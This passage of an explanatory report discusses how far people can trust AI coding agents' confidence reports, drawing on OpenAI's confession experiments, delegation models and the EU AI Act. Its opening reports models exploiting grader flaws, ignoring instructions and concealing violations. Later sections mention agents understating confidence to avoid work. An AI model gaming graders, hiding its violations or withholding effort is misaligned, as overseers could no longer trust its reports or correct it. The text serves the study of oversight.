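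The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing facts, ignoring instructions and exploiting flaws in a grading system. The model often admitted what it had done, even when its main answer concealed it, and training modestly improved its honesty. OpenAI reported that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over the tests.

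That percentage is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model broke an instruction in 40% of cases, it concealed or overlooked about one violation in nine. If it did so in only 10% of cases, it left 44% of its violations unreported. The difference matters less to someone reading a confession that reports no violations. Assuming that the model never confesses to something it didn't do, the chance that such a confession omits a violation would be about 7% in the first case and 5% in the second.

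OpenAI's confession method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward. This is plausible when the violation is blatant, because a false account must be consistent and get past the judge, but less plausible when the judge can't detect the violation. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

A confession also differs from a confidence report in that it describes what the model has done, so it can't help anyone decide whether to start a task. It also can't reveal errors the model hasn't detected. If a model wrongly judges that its patch works, it can honestly report no fault. Confessions therefore address the incentive to mislead more directly than they address errors of self-assessment, which may be the larger problem near the limit of competence. Separating the rewards could still be useful for confidence reports, as long as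 reporting low confidence doesn't reduce the agent's reward for the task.

### What a stakeholder would need

Someone who depends on an agent, such as a customer, a manager or a regulator, could reasonably ask for four things before giving weight to its reports:

- a track record of reports and outcomes for this type of task and this version of the model
- outcomes that somebody other than the agent has checked
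- reports that the agent could not change after the outcome was known
- a definite consequence when confidence is low.

The first requires many checked outcomes. Jones makes trustworthiness relative to a domain because people are more competent in some domains than in others. The same is true of language models. At 100 checked outcomes per type of task, the number used in the section on recalibration, 20 types would need 2,000 outcomes at a single level of confidence. A new version of the model may behave differently and make part of that record obsolete. A company can use some evidence from earlier versions and similar tasks, but it is then assuming that they are similar enough, which it should test on at least a small new sample.

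Independent checks matter because an agent that misunderstands a task will grade its own work by the same misunderstanding. In the example of the 100 patches, the agent would count 92 successes, and its reports of 95% would look almost perfectly calibrated. The person who checks should also have no stake in the answer, which excludes a vendor that chooses the tasks for its own marketing.

A time-stamped log can satisfy the third condition. Without one, an agent could report 90% confidence, fail, and then say it had always had doubts, and no one could hold it to either statement. The log must include every report. Otherwise, a vendor could record ten forecasts and publish only the one that came true.

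The fourth condition is that the report affects what the supervisor does. If the supervisor merges every patch regardless, even an accurate report of 40% confidence has no effect. A report of low confidence should change how the task is handled, for instance by adding a test or a second reviewer. If it reduces the agent's reward instead, the agent will have a reason to stop reporting low confidence.

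The amount of evidence needed to trust an agent depends on how its work will be used. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of the same patch. In the first, a developer reads the patch before accepting it, so she will probably notice if it is wrong. In the second, the agent commits the patch without review, and a subtle fault may stay hidden until the software fails in use. Someone relying on the unreviewed patch needs much stronger evidence, especially about how severe a failure would be and how easily she could recover from it.

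V and colleagues also describe a chain of agents in which one writes the software's requirements, another designs the architecture, and a third writes the code. A developer who approves the design without rereading it line by line is still relying on the second agent when she accepts the third agent's code. The coding agent may report a calibrated 90% confidence that its code fits the design, but that figure doesn't account for flaws in the design itself. As with several requirements at once, the chance that every part is right can be much lower than the chance for any one part, so the developer needs a track record for the whole chain. V and colleagues offer their conceptual framework as a foundation for later empirical work.

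### Authority from results

A company could also give an agent authority on the basis of its results and pay little attention to its stated confidence. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, builds a mathematical model of this policy. At each decision, an AI system makes a recommendation $u^{AI}$, and an established process that the organisation has validated makes another, $u^{Ref}$. The organisation acts on a mixture,

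$$u^{Exec} = \alpha\,u^{AI} + (1-\alpha)\,u^{Ref},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the authority given to the AI. If the AI would put 60% of a fund into shares, the established process would put in 40%, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the fund puts in 45%. The organisation revises $\alpha$ as evidence about the AI accumulates, and can fall back on the established process if the risk becomes too great.

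Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations and on historical market data. The policy scored best on the model's own measure of good governance when the AI was fragile, improving or of high quality. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the established process did better, because it spent less time on bad advice.

Dixon also reports that the policy is robust to changes in stated confidence alone. This follows from the design principle that trust should depend mainly on externally validated evidence and risk, not on the system's declarations about itself. The result shows that the design works as Dixon intended, but it is not evidence that confidence reports lack information.

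This robustness is valuable because a vendor can't win more authority for its agent by inflating the figures. But a policy that ignored the reports would give the agent the same authority on every task of a given type, much as reporter A in the invented example gives every task the same figure. A company could instead use the agent's record to recalibrate its reports, and revise the correction as results come in. The agent would then earn authority through its results but could still warn about a particular task.

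Mixing recommendations also suits investments better than software, because a patch is either merged or not. A coding agent would have to gain authority in steps, such as permission to propose a change, then to edit a test copy, then to merge minor changes without review.

### Developers' rules and legal duties

The two developers whose models appear most often in these experiments both have guidelines for model behavior that call for honest statements of confidence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. It should also be honest about what it did and didn't do, and should not secretly withhold effort on a task. These rules cover both an agent that overstates its confidence and one that understates it to avoid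 work.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to express uncertainty when it would matter to the user's decision. It ranks results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This order discourages bluffing, but it doesn't determine when a model should decline to answer, because that depends on how much better each result is than the next.

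Both documents state the developers' aims, not measured results. Both companies' agents were overconfident in the software repair experiments, although those experiments came before or only shortly after the current version of Anthropic's document.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose among job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to give the organisation using the system instructions that state how accurate it is and what foreseeable circumstances may reduce its accuracy. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate throughout its life and the instructions to declare its level of accuracy.

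These articles come close to requiring a published limit of competence, but they don't require the system to state its confidence in each task. A provider could probably comply with a table of tested error rates and a way for a person to intervene. Many coding agents will fall outside the high-risk category, since it depends mainly on what people use a system for. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.
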